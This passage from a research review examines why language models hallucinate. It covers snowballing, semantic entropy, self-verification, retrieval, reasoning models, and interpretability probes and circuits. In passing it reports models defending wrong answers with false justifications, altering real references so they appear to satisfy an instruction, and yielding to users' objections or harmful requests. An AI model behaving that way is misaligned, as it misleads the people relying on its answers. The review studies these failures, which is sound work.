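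Direct answers are improving. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang et al., 2026) found that models' ability to reason without writing out the steps closely tracks improvements in pretraining. A better model can use its fixed number of layers more effectively, so a failure by an older model is weak evidence of a permanent limit.

### Facts the model never learned

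Extra computation cannot replace missing information. Suppose that neither the training text nor the prompt contains a person's birthday or any clue to it. Any date the model gives has a 1 in 365 chance of being right. Reasoning for an hour or taking a vote among a thousand answers does not change that chance. This limit applies to a single pass and to every other method that adds no outside information.

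Arbuzov and colleagues explain the failure of voting differently. They argue that a gap in knowledge produces the same error in every sample, whereas reasoning errors vary and so cancel out. The three different birthdays for Adam Kalai do not fit this account. Voting fails there because none of the answers is based on evidence, although the disagreement shows that the model is guessing.

The best reply to this argument is that few facts are completely isolated. If the training text gives the birthday of someone's twin, a model can work out the missing date by combining two facts, and reasoning may help it do so. A model may also have learned a fact but fail to recall it, so a wrong answer does not prove that the information is missing. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, rewording a question was sometimes enough to get the right answer.

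Partial information can also support a less specific answer. Kalai and colleagues contrast "September 30" with "Sometime in autumn", and the vaguer answer may be the most a model can justify. A model with no useful information can avoid a falsehood only by looking the fact up or abstaining, and in a single pass it can only abstain.

### Why none of these limits rules out abstention

The three arguments explain different kinds of hallucination. Commitment can explain why a long answer keeps going wrong after an early mistake, an effect that experiments on "snowballing" measure. Limited computation can explain errors on questions with many dependent steps, even when the prompt contains every fact needed. Missing information can explain invented birthdays and other made-up short answers about obscure subjects. None of the three explains why a model repeats a common myth, since the myth is in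 the training text and repeating it takes little computation.

These limits do not make hallucination inevitable. Kalai and colleagues' program with a small database, if its calculator were removed, could have all three limits and still never state a falsehood. It could write each stored answer or "I don't know" one token at a time, without revising any token and with little computation for each, and it would lack almost every fact in the world.

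A language model has a harder task because it must decide when to abstain without such a clear test. For some questions the decision is easy. A list of 10,000 rearrangements is clearly too long for a direct answer, and declining loses almost nothing if the alternative is a guess. For other questions, checking an answer may take as much work as solving the problem, so a cautious model would have to decline some questions it could have answered.

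A model can abstain on an obscure fact without working out the correct answer, but it needs some internal sign that it has not learned the fact. Whether networks have such a sign is an empirical question. The sign would be most useful before the first token, but a model can still avoid a false claim after a bad opening. For example, after writing "Adam Kalai was born on", it can continue with "a date I don't know".

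## Experiments comparing one pass with several

Researchers can test whether answering in a single pass caused an error by keeping the model fixed and adding a step, such as reasoning, a second sample, a check or a search. If the model then answers correctly without any new information, writing the answer straight through contributed to the error. If it is still wrong, the error has another cause. Every added step uses more computation, and several also lose some correct answers.

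### Snowballing

If the commitment argument is right, a model will support an early mistake with further false claims. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, tested this on GPT-4 and on ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. They wrote 1,500 yes-or-no questions that should be too hard for a model to settle before it produces its first token. The three sets of questions covered whether a number was prime, whether any US senator had represented a certain state and attended a certain college, and whether a list of 12 flights connected two cities.

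GPT-4 nearly always opened with "Yes" or "No", and it was wrong on 83.4% of the questions. It then justified the wrong answer. For example, it answered that 9,677 is not prime because 13 × 745 = 9,677, but in a new session it answered that 13 is not a factor. When the researchers asked about the false justifications separately, GPT-4 rejected 87% of its own and ChatGPT rejected 67% of its own.

Adding "Let's think step by step" to each question lowered GPT-4's error rate to 3.9% and ChatGPT's from 60.1% to 9.4%, but made the responses longer. On the senator questions, GPT-4's error rate fell from 87% to zero, so missing facts cannot explain those errors. Raising the temperature to 0.9 barely helped, and GPT-4 still answered 81.7% of questions incorrectly.

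The 83.4% figure is a poor guide to error rates on ordinary questions, because the correct answer never varied within a set. Every number was prime, and no such senator or route existed, so a model that tends to open with the same word could be wrong almost every time. The justifications were all false too, which favours a model that tends to answer "no" when asked to check them. The improvement from reasoning is harder to explain by a bias toward one answer, since it required more "yes" answers for the prime numbers and more "no" answers for the other two sets.

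A more recent study, *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026), looked for the same effect in conversations about law, research, medicine and coding. It tested models from 2025, with a second model playing the user and asking two follow-up questions. Later answers contained more hallucinations than first answers, except in coding, where hallucinations became rarer as the questions narrowed. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in first answers reappeared in later ones.

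*PHRBench* (2026) tested 18 models on science and programming questions with either a true or a false statement added. GPT-5.2 answered 61.6% correctly with the true statement and 44.7% with the false one. The average drop across models was 7.7 percentage points. GPT-5.2 explicitly corrected the false statement in only 3.7% of its responses.

These models had not written the false statements themselves, so the experiment doesn't test whether a model sticks to its own earlier errors. Some of the planted statements also misreported the conditions of the problem, and a model that accepts them is partly following the text it was given. These statements caused the largest drop in accuracy, while planting an outdated scientific theory left accuracy almost unchanged.

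Reasoning models can also fail to recover from an early error. *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) reports that when the first reasoning step was wrong, the final answer was usually wrong too. A hard question could cause both errors, so this is weaker evidence of snowballing than a model rejecting its own claims.

### Repeated sampling and semantic entropy

When a model confabulates, its answer changes from one attempt to the next. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, turned this into a measurement:

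1. Sample ten answers to the same question at temperature 1.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other in the context of the question, which a second language model judges.
3. Calculate how evenly the answers are spread over the groups.

In the simplest version, if $n_i$ of the $M$ answers fall into group $i$, the semantic entropy is

$$\mathrm{SE} = -\sum_i \frac{n_i}{M}\,\ln\frac{n_i}{M}$$

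For example, suppose a model answers ten times when asked for Adam Kalai's birthday. Six answers mean 3 July, three mean 15 June and one means 1 January. (These are the dates that DeepSeek-V3 gave Kalai and colleagues, but the counts are invented.) The semantic entropy is

$$-(0.6\ln 0.6 + 0.3\ln 0.3 + 0.1\ln 0.1) \approx 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90$$

The formula uses only the sizes of the groups, so it gives the same result whether the largest group is right or wrong. If all ten answers agree, the entropy is zero even if they are false:

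| Ten answers to one question | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|
| Ten different birthdays | 2.30 |
| Three birthdays, given six, three and one times | 0.90 |
| "Paris" ten times, for the capital of France | 0 |
| "Seven years of bad luck" ten times, for what happens if you smash a mirror | 0 |

Semantic entropy can therefore detect confabulations but not a misconception that the model repeats every time, a limit that Farquhar and colleagues state themselves.

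The experiments covered five sets of questions and six open models from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families. For a randomly chosen pair of one correct and one wrong answer, semantic entropy was higher for the wrong one about 79% of the time, compared with 69% for entropy calculated from the exact wording. The wrong answers included stable errors, which the method cannot detect, so it is probably better at finding confabulations than the 79% suggests.

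This check takes a lot of computation for a short reply, because it requires generating ten more answers and comparing them with each other. Grouping the answers by meaning can also go wrong. In one case, a model gave the launch date of a television service sometimes as 1 October 1998 and sometimes as just 1998. The method treated these as different answers and flagged a correct reply.

For long answers, the procedure needs more steps. Farquhar and colleagues split GPT-4's biographies of 21 little-known people into 150 claims. For each claim, they had a model write questions that the claim would answer, then sampled three new answers to each question. This method detected false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true.

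High entropy shows that an answer is doubtful but does not supply a better one. The system can then abstain or search, but abstaining loses some answers that would have been correct.

### Random guesses and persistent misconceptions

Changing the prompt can also separate unstable errors from stable ones. In *Rethinking Hallucinations*, Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) gave 16 older open models multiple-choice questions from eight benchmarks. They repeated each question with different wording, or with the options or worked examples reordered. A model's choice counted as consistent if two randomly chosen versions of the prompt produced the same choice at least 80% of the time. With ten versions, the model would have to make the same choice at least nine times.

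Models with similar accuracy differed widely in consistency. On Med-HALT, a medical benchmark, Llama 2 (13B, chat version) and Llama 3 (8B, instruction-tuned) both got about 35% of the questions right. But Llama 2 changed its choice at least once on about 60% of the questions, and Llama 3 did so on 31%.

The kind of error also depended on the subject. Errors on TruthfulQA, the set of questions about common misconceptions, were mostly consistent, while errors on Med-HALT were much more often random. On each, models answered roughly 25% to 30% of the questions correctly with the usual prompt, but only 15% to 20% both correctly and consistently, so some of their correct answers were lucky guesses.

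Ganesh and colleagues then tested four methods of detecting hallucinations, all based on the model's uncertainty, on three benchmarks. Average detection scores differed significantly between consistent and inconsistent answers in eleven of the twelve combinations of method and benchmark, but between correct and wrong answers in only six. On TruthfulQA, no method significantly separated correct answers from wrong ones. These results come from real errors and support the point about semantic entropy, although comparing averages could miss a weaker ability to tell individual answers apart.

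Multiple-choice questions may make a model look more random than it would in ordinary use, where users don't shuffle a list of options. The study also did not check whether automatic rewording preserved each question's meaning.

### Drafting and checking

Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, had a model check its own draft without looking anything up. The model drafts an answer, writes questions that would test the draft's claims, answers those questions, and then rewrites the draft.

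In their example, a chatbot lists Hillary Clinton among politicians born in New York. Asked separately where Clinton was born, it correctly answers Chicago, and the final list omits the name. The table shows results for Llama 65B, a base model from 2023, with the best version of the method for each task:

| Measure | Draft only | After checking |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong names per list | 2.95 | 0.68 |
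| Correct names per list | 0.59 | 0.38 |
| Share of claims in biographies that were supported | 55.9% | 71.4% |
| Claims per biography | 16.6 | 12.3 |

On the lists, checking removed over three quarters of the wrong names but also more than a third of the correct ones. On the biographies, it removed a much smaller share of the supported claims. Multiplying the last two rows gives about 9.3 supported claims per biography before checking and 8.8 after, while unsupported claims fell from about 7.3 to 3.5.

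The method worked better when the model answered the test questions without its draft in context. In the biographies, the share of supported claims was 60.8% with the draft in context and 63.7% without it. It reached 71.4% when the model also compared each new answer with the draft. The benefit of removing the draft fits the snowballing results, since a model is more likely to repeat an earlier claim that is in its context.

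Open questions also worked better than yes-or-no questions, because models tended to answer yes whether or not the claim in the question was true. With $k$ test questions, the most thorough version takes about $2k + 3$ separate prompts, or 27 for a biography with 12 questions.

A model that has learned a fact wrongly will probably give the same wrong answer to the original question and the test question. Dhuliawala and colleagues accept that the model's own knowledge limits the improvement. On very rare facts, a system that searched for documents still did better.

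### When models fail to correct themselves

Asking a model to review its own work can also make the answer worse. In *SAFE*, Kwon, Yoon and Hwang (2026) gave models questions that require combining facts from several of ten supplied passages. The models reasoned one step at a time. In one condition they checked each step themselves, and in another a separate verifier model compared each step with the passages and explained how to fix errors.

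| Model | No check | Checks itself | Separate verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 66.6% | 74.3% | 85.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 (14B) | 80.7% | 75.1% | 85.6% |
| Average of five small models | 76.7% | 75.2% | 85.6% |
| GPT-5.4 mini (smaller test) | 86.7% | 84.3% | 90.0% |

Self-checking helped the weakest of the five small models and hurt others. The last row comes from only 300 questions, so the drop for GPT-5.4 mini could be due to chance, but Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite showed a similar drop. Kwon and colleagues cite two earlier findings consistent with these results. Jie Huang and colleagues found in 2023 that models often cannot correct their own reasoning without outside information, and Gladys Tyen and colleagues found in 2024 that the main difficulty is finding the mistake.

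The comparison exaggerates the advantage of a separate checker. Kwon and colleagues trained the verifier on 11,500 examples of valid and faulty steps, many labelled by a much larger model, whereas the models that checked themselves had no such training. The experiment shows that a trained verifier works well when given the evidence, but not how much of the gain comes from using a second model.

This seems to conflict with Chain-of-Verification, which also uses only the model itself. The results may differ because the model is prompted differently. Chain-of-Verification prompts the model for the fact again without showing it the draft, so the model has to recall the fact again. In the self-checking condition, the model judges a step it has just written, with that step in view.

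Checks inside a reasoning model's own text can also fail. In *Detection and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. In some of its faulty reasoning, the model reached a correct step and then changed it to an incorrect one while checking it, a pattern they call spurious verification. They selected these cases for unusual internal activity, so the results don't show how often the pattern occurs.

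### Retrieval and search

A search can supply a fact that the model never learned, which reasoning and resampling cannot do. Kwon and colleagues removed one necessary passage from each question and trained the verifier to write a search query when evidence was missing. Three small models answered 44.9% of the questions correctly without the search and 85.8% with it. The missing passage was always in the collection they searched, which made the task easier than searching the web.

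Fan and colleagues tested real web searches. Models had to cite a source for every factual claim, and an automatic judge looked up the source. The judge counted a claim as hallucinated if the source did not exist or did not support it. On questions about research papers, the failure rates were:

| Model | Wrong or invented source | Claim not supported by the source |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 28.1% | 73.8% |
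| The same, with search | 6.4% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% |
| The same, with search | 7.0% | 29.5% |

Search removed most of the invented sources but left many claims that went beyond the cited source. One reason is that the models could not open PDF files, so they often cited papers they had not read in full. The judge also makes mistakes. It agreed with human annotators 87.9% of the time on whether a source supported a claim.

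Search made some results slightly worse. GPT-5.2's hallucination rate on legal questions rose from 33.5% to 35.6% of claims. In coding, where the judge looked for invented packages and functions, Opus 4.5's rate rose from 25.7% to 29.0% of responses.

Retrieval can also make answers less stable. Ganesh and colleagues added Wikipedia passages to their questions, choosing them by matching words. More answers became consistently correct, but models now gave varying answers to some questions they had consistently got wrong, because a small change in wording brought up a different passage.

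### Reasoning models and factual errors

The strongest evidence against extra reasoning seems to come from OpenAI, which reported in 2025 that its reasoning models o3 and o4-mini made more false claims about people than o1, an earlier reasoning model. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) cites two research groups that found reasoning models hallucinated more often than other models on tests that included simple factual questions.

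*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), another survey, reaches the same conclusion. One explanation it reports is that reinforcement learning that rewards only the final answer keeps the model's predictions uncertain while it explores, which can push it toward wrong answers.

None of this shows that writing out reasoning causes factual errors. OpenAI compared models that all reason before answering, and those models differed in size and training. Comparing a reasoning model with an ordinary one has a similar problem, because the reasoning model's additional training may have damaged its recall or made it more willing to guess.

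Fan and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of reasoning by turning it on and off within a model family. Without search, reasoning lowered the average hallucination rate from 71.8% to 64.8% for GPT-5 and from 58.8% to 53.8% for GPT-5.2. DeepSeek-V3.2's rate rose slightly, from 75.8% to 76.8%. These rates are high because the questions demand detailed claims with citations. Newer models have since replaced those tested.

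More reasoning did not reliably reduce hallucination further. On the legal questions, GPT-5.2 hallucinated in 46.4% of claims with no reasoning, 28.8% with a little, 33.5% with a medium amount and 25.7% with the most. Opus 4.5's rate stayed near 45% at every setting. Models also wrote longer answers when they reasoned more, which gave them more chances to be wrong.

In a separate test with short questions about obscure or invented things, reasoning also had mixed effects on abstention, making GPT-5.2 abstain more often and DeepSeek less often. Earlier research cited by Fan and colleagues found that reasoning generally makes models less likely to abstain. Reasoning can thus reveal that an answer lacks support, but in some models it leads to an answer anyway.

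### Distorting facts to follow instructions

When a model cannot easily satisfy an instruction, reasoning can introduce factual errors. Niimi (2026), in *Distortion Instead of Hallucination*, asked GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash for ten well-known journal articles on each of 25 topics in computer science, where much of the best-known work appears at conferences rather than in journals. The models could not search, and the prompt required them to fill in every field of each reference, so they had no way to abstain. Students then looked up all the references.

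| Result, as a share of 250 references | GPT-5.2, no reasoning | GPT-5.2, reasoning | Gemini 3 Flash, minimal reasoning | Gemini 3 Flash, high reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real, but not a journal article | 74.8% | 13.2% | 66.0% | 26.0% |
| Real, but altered to look like a journal article | 4.8% | 10.8% | 6.8% | 12.8% |
| Invented | 8.0% | 10.8% | 6.0% | 12.0% |

Without reasoning, both models mostly ignored the instruction and gave real conference papers. With reasoning, they followed it far more often but also altered more real references. For example, one model described Autoformer, a NeurIPS paper, as an IEEE journal article and added a volume and page numbers. A reader who searched for the title would find a real paper and might not notice the false details.

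Niimi concludes that reasoning replaces honest violations of the instruction with errors that are harder to detect. This is true of some references, but reasoning also made errors much less common overall. Based on the sum of the three error rates, the share of references with none of these errors rose from about 12% without reasoning to 65% with it for GPT-5.2, and from 21% to 49% for Gemini. Some of the references without these errors may still contain smaller mistakes, such as a wrong page number.

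With reasoning, the number of references that were accurate in every detail rose from 140 to 166 for GPT-5.2 but fell from 158 to 123 for Gemini. These counts include references that didn't follow the instruction. The increase in invented references was statistically significant only for Gemini.

Reasoning reduced one kind of faithfulness error, ignoring the instruction, but increased factual errors. The experiment did not test whether the models would distort as many references if the prompt let them return fewer than ten or leave a field blank.

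### Which errors extra passes remove

Extra passes work best when a model can produce the right answer under some conditions but not in its first attempt. Reasoning first helps when the answer depends on several steps, and asking about a claim separately helps when the draft misleads the model. Repeated sampling identifies many answers that the model has made up on the spot, which a system can then withhold.

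Errors that stay the same in every sample are much harder to remove without outside information. A model that has learned a myth is likely to repeat it in its draft, when it checks the draft, and in further samples. A search can correct the myth and supply facts the model never learned, but the model may still misreport what it finds. None of these experiments eliminated all errors while the model continued to answer a wide range of questions.

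When a model invents an answer, the extra passes mostly reveal uncertainty that was already in its probabilities before it wrote the first sample. If the network has a usable internal sign of that uncertainty, it could abstain in a single pass, without generating ten samples.

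## What the network's internal activity shows

Researchers look for signs of hallucination in a network's internal activity, the numbers its layers compute as it processes text. Some record this activity and test whether it predicts errors, which can show only a correlation. Others change the activity and see whether the answer changes, which can provide evidence of a cause.

### Probes for correctness

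A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a network's internal activity while leaving the network unchanged. They ask the network thousands of questions, record its activity at a chosen layer and token, label each answer right or wrong, and train the probe to predict the label. The usual measure of success is AUROC, the chance that the probe ranks a random correct answer above a random wrong one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

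In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to predict, from the question alone, the probability that they knew the answer. The predictions were good and partly carried over to new tasks, but were poorly calibrated there. *A Survey on the Honesty of Large Language Models* (2024) cites a 2023 probe by Azaria and Mitchell that distinguished true statements from false ones with 71% to 83% accuracy.

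Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, asked where in a response the signal is strongest. In "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", the exact answer is "Hartford". The table shows AUROC for two post-trained models on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions:

| Method | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest token score within the exact answer | 0.75 | 0.79 |
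| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Probe at the end of the question | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Probe at the exact answer | 0.85 | 0.83 |

The third row matters most for a single pass. Before the model wrote anything, a probe could predict errors about as well as the output scores could afterwards. Orgad and colleagues left out questions the model declined to answer, so the model went on to make these errors even though the signal was present. The probe at the exact answer predicts errors better, but by then the model has already written the answer.

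Like semantic entropy, internal activity reveals confabulations more readily than stable errors. Orgad and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each question and trained further probes to predict the pattern of answers. The probes were good at identifying questions that drew more than ten different answers (AUROC 0.84 to 0.90), but much worse at identifying those on which the model kept giving the same wrong answer (0.59 to 0.67).

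They then used a probe to choose among the 30 answers. Accuracy rose by 30 to 40 percentage points in some categories where the model had no preference for the right answer. They conclude that a model can encode the right answer and still write a wrong one. The experiment shows that a trained probe can find the information, but not that the model could use it to write the right answer in one pass.

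A newer result suggests that a model's internal activity can reflect uncertainty that barely shows in its output. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) describes tests that kept a question's wording fixed and changed only the entity. On questions about capitals, internal activity in Gemma 2 2B separated unknown entities from known ones with an AUROC of 0.978, compared with 0.552 for output uncertainty. The internal signal still reached 0.96 on a subset where an entity's prominence didn't indicate whether it was known. The test used only 59 groups of questions.

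### The "can't answer" circuit in Claude

To intervene in a network's internal activity, researchers need a more specific target than a probe provides. One such target is a feature, a direction in that activity with an identifiable meaning, such as "sport" or "unfamiliar name". Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so researchers train a second network to describe the activity as a combination of features, only a few of which are active at once. They label each feature by reading the texts that activate it.

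Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used 30 million features to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in October 2024. Asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model apologized that it could find no definitive record of such a person. Asked about Michael Jordan, it answered "Basketball". They trace the difference to a circuit, a group of features that influence one another:

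1. Features that respond to almost any chat prompt activate a group of "can't answer" features. Declining is therefore the default.
2. The name "Michael Batkin" activates "unfamiliar name" features, which strengthen the "can't answer" features.
3. The word "sport" activates features that favour naming a sport, but the push toward an apology is stronger.
4. The name "Michael Jordan" instead activates "known entity" and "known answer" features. These suppress the "can't answer" features, so the model names a sport.

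The researchers then strengthened the "known answer" features in the Batkin prompt, and the model named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. When they weakened those features in the Jordan prompt, it sometimes gave words such as "Underspecified" instead of an answer.

A name the model only partly recognizes can switch off its default of declining, even when it doesn't know the answer. When asked for one paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper he did not write. Several "known answer" features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan. Suppressing them strongly enough made the model decline. The model declined without intervention when asked about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher who co-wrote the study. Activating the same features made it invent an answer.

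This could help explain why chatbots invent references. A model may have seen an author's name many times in training but learned few of the author's titles, and in this circuit the name alone can be enough to let the model answer. But Karpathy is one case, and the circuit is only a partial account. The method gave Lindsey and colleagues satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their interventions also had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity, and activating the "unfamiliar name" features did not stop the model from naming Jordan's sport.

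### Entity recognition in open models

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had already found similar features in Gemma 2, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, and Llama 3.1 8B. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. An entity counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. For each feature they calculated

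$$s^{\text{unknown}} = f^{\text{unknown}} - f^{\text{known}}$$

where each $f$ is the share of entities in that group that activate the feature. A score of 1 would mean that the feature responds to every unknown entity and no known one. They chose the feature whose lowest score across the four types of entity was highest, so that it would work for films as well as players. In Gemma 2 2B, this feature responded to the invented player "Wilson Brown", the misspelled "Michael Joordan" and the non-existent film "20 Angry Men".

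The researchers tested the "unknown entity" feature on 100 questions about unknown entities. Strengthening it made Gemma 2 2B decline almost every question. Altering the network so that it could no longer produce activity in this feature's direction greatly reduced refusals. Strengthening the "known entity" feature reduced them only slightly, although in one example it made the model invent facts about Wilson Brown. The effects were weaker in the two larger models. The added activity was about twice the size of the network's normal activity at that point, so the experiment is better evidence of what the feature can do than of how much it does in ordinary use.

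Part of the mechanism is visible in the attention heads that collect facts about an entity and carry them to the end of the prompt. Strengthening the "unknown entity" feature made these heads attend less to the entity's name, even for known entities.

Ferrando and colleagues found the features in the base model, and changing them also altered refusals in the chat model. This suggests that pretraining produces the ability to recognize a name and that post-training connects that ability to refusing.

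Researchers also looked for features that predict errors when the model does not refuse. In the chat version of Gemma 2B, one feature that was active just before the answer predicted wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.732. In ordinary text, this feature responds to undisclosed or undetermined facts, such as a fire whose cause is still under investigation. The result is only a correlation, so it does not show that the feature causes the errors.

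*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) connects a more general measure of confidence to abstention. Researchers recorded models' confidence on multiple-choice questions without an option to abstain, then added the option. The proposed rule for the probability of abstaining is

$$P(\text{abstain}) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{T-C}{\tau}\right)$$

where $C$ is the confidence, $T$ is a threshold, $\tau$ sets how sharp the threshold is, and $\sigma$ is a function that rises smoothly from 0 to 1. With invented values of 0.7 for $T$ and 0.1 for $\tau$, a model would abstain 88% of the time at a confidence of 0.5 and 12% of the time at 0.9. The paper concludes that confidence both predicts and drives abstention, but does not claim that this rule describes the steps inside a single run of the network.

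### H-neurons

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, looked for individual neurons linked to hallucination. They sampled ten answers from a model to each TriviaQA question and kept 1,000 questions that it always got right and 1,000 that it always got wrong. They measured the size of each neuron's output relative to its layer's output while the model wrote the answer. They then trained a classifier to predict from these measurements whether the answer was wrong, with a penalty that forced it to rely on few neurons. They gave the name H-neurons to those whose output the classifier counted as evidence of a wrong answer.

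The classifiers used between 1 and 35 of every 100,000 neurons. On new TriviaQA answers from six models, they were right 70% to 84% of the time, compared with 56% to 68% for classifiers using the same number of randomly chosen neurons. On questions about invented things, accuracy ranged from 96.7% for Llama 3.3 70B to 43.1% for Llama 3.1 8B, which is worse than guessing.

To test for a causal effect, Gao and colleagues multiplied the neurons' activity by factors from 0 to 3. Higher factors generally made models more likely to accept false premises (such as that cats have feathers), follow misleading passages, abandon a correct answer when a user objected, and obey harmful instructions. They conclude that the neurons encode "over-compliance", a tendency to satisfy a request even when doing so means being untruthful or unsafe. The experiments support a link with compliance more directly than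 a link with invented facts, because none of the four tests measured errors on ordinary factual questions.

H-neurons seem to arise in pretraining. Classifiers built from post-trained models also predicted errors in the corresponding base models, and in most models, post-training changed H-neurons less than other neurons. This evidence is correlational because Gao and colleagues did not alter the neurons in base models.

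Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, repeated the work on Gemma 3 4B and a medical version of it. Their classifiers also predicted errors, with an AUROC of 0.81 on TriviaQA and 0.97 on biomedical questions for the standard model. But 19 of the 22 neurons they found in the standard model closely tracked others that the classifier had left out. When they changed the penalty so that the classifier could spread its weight over more neurons, at most a quarter of the original neurons remained near the top of the ranking. So a few neurons are enough to predict errors, but many other small sets would probably predict them just as well.

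Switching the neurons off lowered the standard model's accuracy on TriviaQA from 49.6% to 47.2%, while switching off random neurons from the same layers lowered it to 48.2%. The random neurons produced a drop more than half as large, though Cavus and colleagues treat the larger drop as confirmation of a causal effect. Their scoring counted refusals as wrong, so some of the difference could come from the model declining to answer more often, which would be the desired effect.

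### Probes on new subjects

A general assistant needs a hallucination signal that works beyond trivia. Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, trained H-neuron classifiers in six fields, using five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The average AUROC was 0.783 in the field a classifier was trained on and 0.563 in a new one. However, the fields included moral judgements, the tone of financial news and security flaws in code. A wrong label on one of these tasks is a different kind of error from an invented birthday, so there is little reason to expect one classifier to detect both.

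Probes transfer better between sets of factual questions. Cavus and colleagues' classifiers scored between 0.63 and 0.87 when they moved between trivia, biomedical and web-search questions. *Lyapunov Probes for Hallucination Detection in Large Foundation Models* (2026) reports that probes trained on TriviaQA did only 5 to 16 percentage points worse on two other sets than probes trained on those sets. Orgad and colleagues also found some transfer between tasks that need similar skills, but between other tasks their probes rarely did better than the output scores.

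One reason probes transfer poorly is that they can learn a shortcut, such as answer length. Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, added the word "True" or "False" after each answer and trained the probe to predict whether that word was accurate. They balanced the examples so that neither the answer's length nor the added word would help the probe predict this. For Gemma 2 2B, an ordinary probe's AUROC fell from 0.77 on TriviaQA to 0.54 on PopQA's more obscure subjects, while theirs fell from 0.76 to 0.65. Their probe did better than the ordinary one in five of six tests on new data. But the added word comes after the answer, so this method checks a finished answer and can't be used to decide in advance whether a model should abstain.

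### Confident errors

Models make some errors with little measurable uncertainty. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) selected questions that a model consistently answered correctly, then asked them again in a different setting, such as a child's request for help with a school project, and the model got some of them wrong. Between 10% and 40% of these wrong answers, depending on the model and the measure of certainty, were above the certainty threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones.

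Errors were more confident after post-training. About a fifth of the base Mistral 7B's errors had a first-token probability of at least 0.5, while about a fifth of the post-trained version's errors had a probability of at least 0.9. The same questions tended to produce confident errors in two different settings, so the errors were not random noise. Simhi and colleagues measured certainty from the model's output, so a probe might still detect some of these errors. *Delusions of Large Language Models* (2025) calls false answers with abnormally high confidence "delusions" and describes them as persisting despite counterevidence.

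A signal for familiar names would also miss many errors about famous people. Hu and colleagues asked a Claude model, on a low reasoning setting, questions about pairs of scientists. The model got both of the underlying facts right in 76% of cases, but chose the wrong scientist in 19% of those. These wrong choices made up 61% of its errors, and a signal that a fact is missing would not have prevented them.

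### Abstaining within one pass

A model can use an internal signal to abstain, but an imperfect signal also costs correct answers. The table gives a rough calculation of the share of correct answers a model would keep, assuming that the signal's scores for the two groups follow bell curves of equal width:

| Signal | Blocks 80% of errors | Blocks 90% | Blocks 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC 0.76 (Mistral 7B, before the answer) | 56% kept | 39% kept | 9% kept |
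| AUROC 0.85 (Mistral 7B, at the exact answer) | 73% kept | 57% kept | 19% kept |
| AUROC 0.978 (Gemma 2 2B, unknown entities) | 98% kept | 94% kept | 70% kept |

The last row comes from a much easier task, recognizing unfamiliar entities in one kind of question. On general trivia, a model that relied on the first signal to block nearly every error would lose about nine in ten of its correct answers. Most of these experiments used small models, and outside researchers can usually read the internal activity of open models only, so these figures may not apply to current leading models.

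The signal can be used more than once during a long answer. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) describes probes that classify each entity in an answer as supported or hallucinated. Flagging a hallucinated name comes too late to prevent that error, but it could stop the model from making further claims about the same entity.

A signal also has no effect unless the network has learned to respond to it. When Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the words "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" without the chat format, it guessed "Pickleball", even though the name was just as unfamiliar as in the chat prompt.

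## Scoring and training a model to say it does not know

Whether a model acts on its internal signs of uncertainty depends partly on the scores developers use to compare models and the rewards they use to train them. The most common score is accuracy, the share of questions a model answers correctly, so a wrong answer and an "I don't know" both score zero.

### Why guessing pays

If an answer has a probability $q$ of being right, giving it earns $q$ points on average, and abstaining earns 0. Guessing therefore scores better on average whenever $q$ is above zero. A model that guessed 365 unknown birthdays would gain about one point and give about 364 wrong answers.

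Kalai and colleagues prove that, on a test scored by accuracy, some guess has a higher expected score than abstaining, whatever the test-taker believes. The grader must accept at least one of a finite number of plausible answers, so the test-taker has to give at least one of them some chance of being right. The proof also covers models that reason or search, because guessing after a failed search still has a higher expected score than abstaining. It describes a model that maximizes its accuracy, which real models may not do.

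### Answering only above a threshold

The usual remedy is to deduct points for errors, as India's engineering entrance exam does and the American SAT once did. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and an error costs $t/(1-t)$ points, where $t$ is a number from 0 up to but not including 1. The expected score for answering is

$$q - (1-q)\,\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{q(1-t)-(1-q)t}{1-t} = \frac{q-t}{1-t}$$

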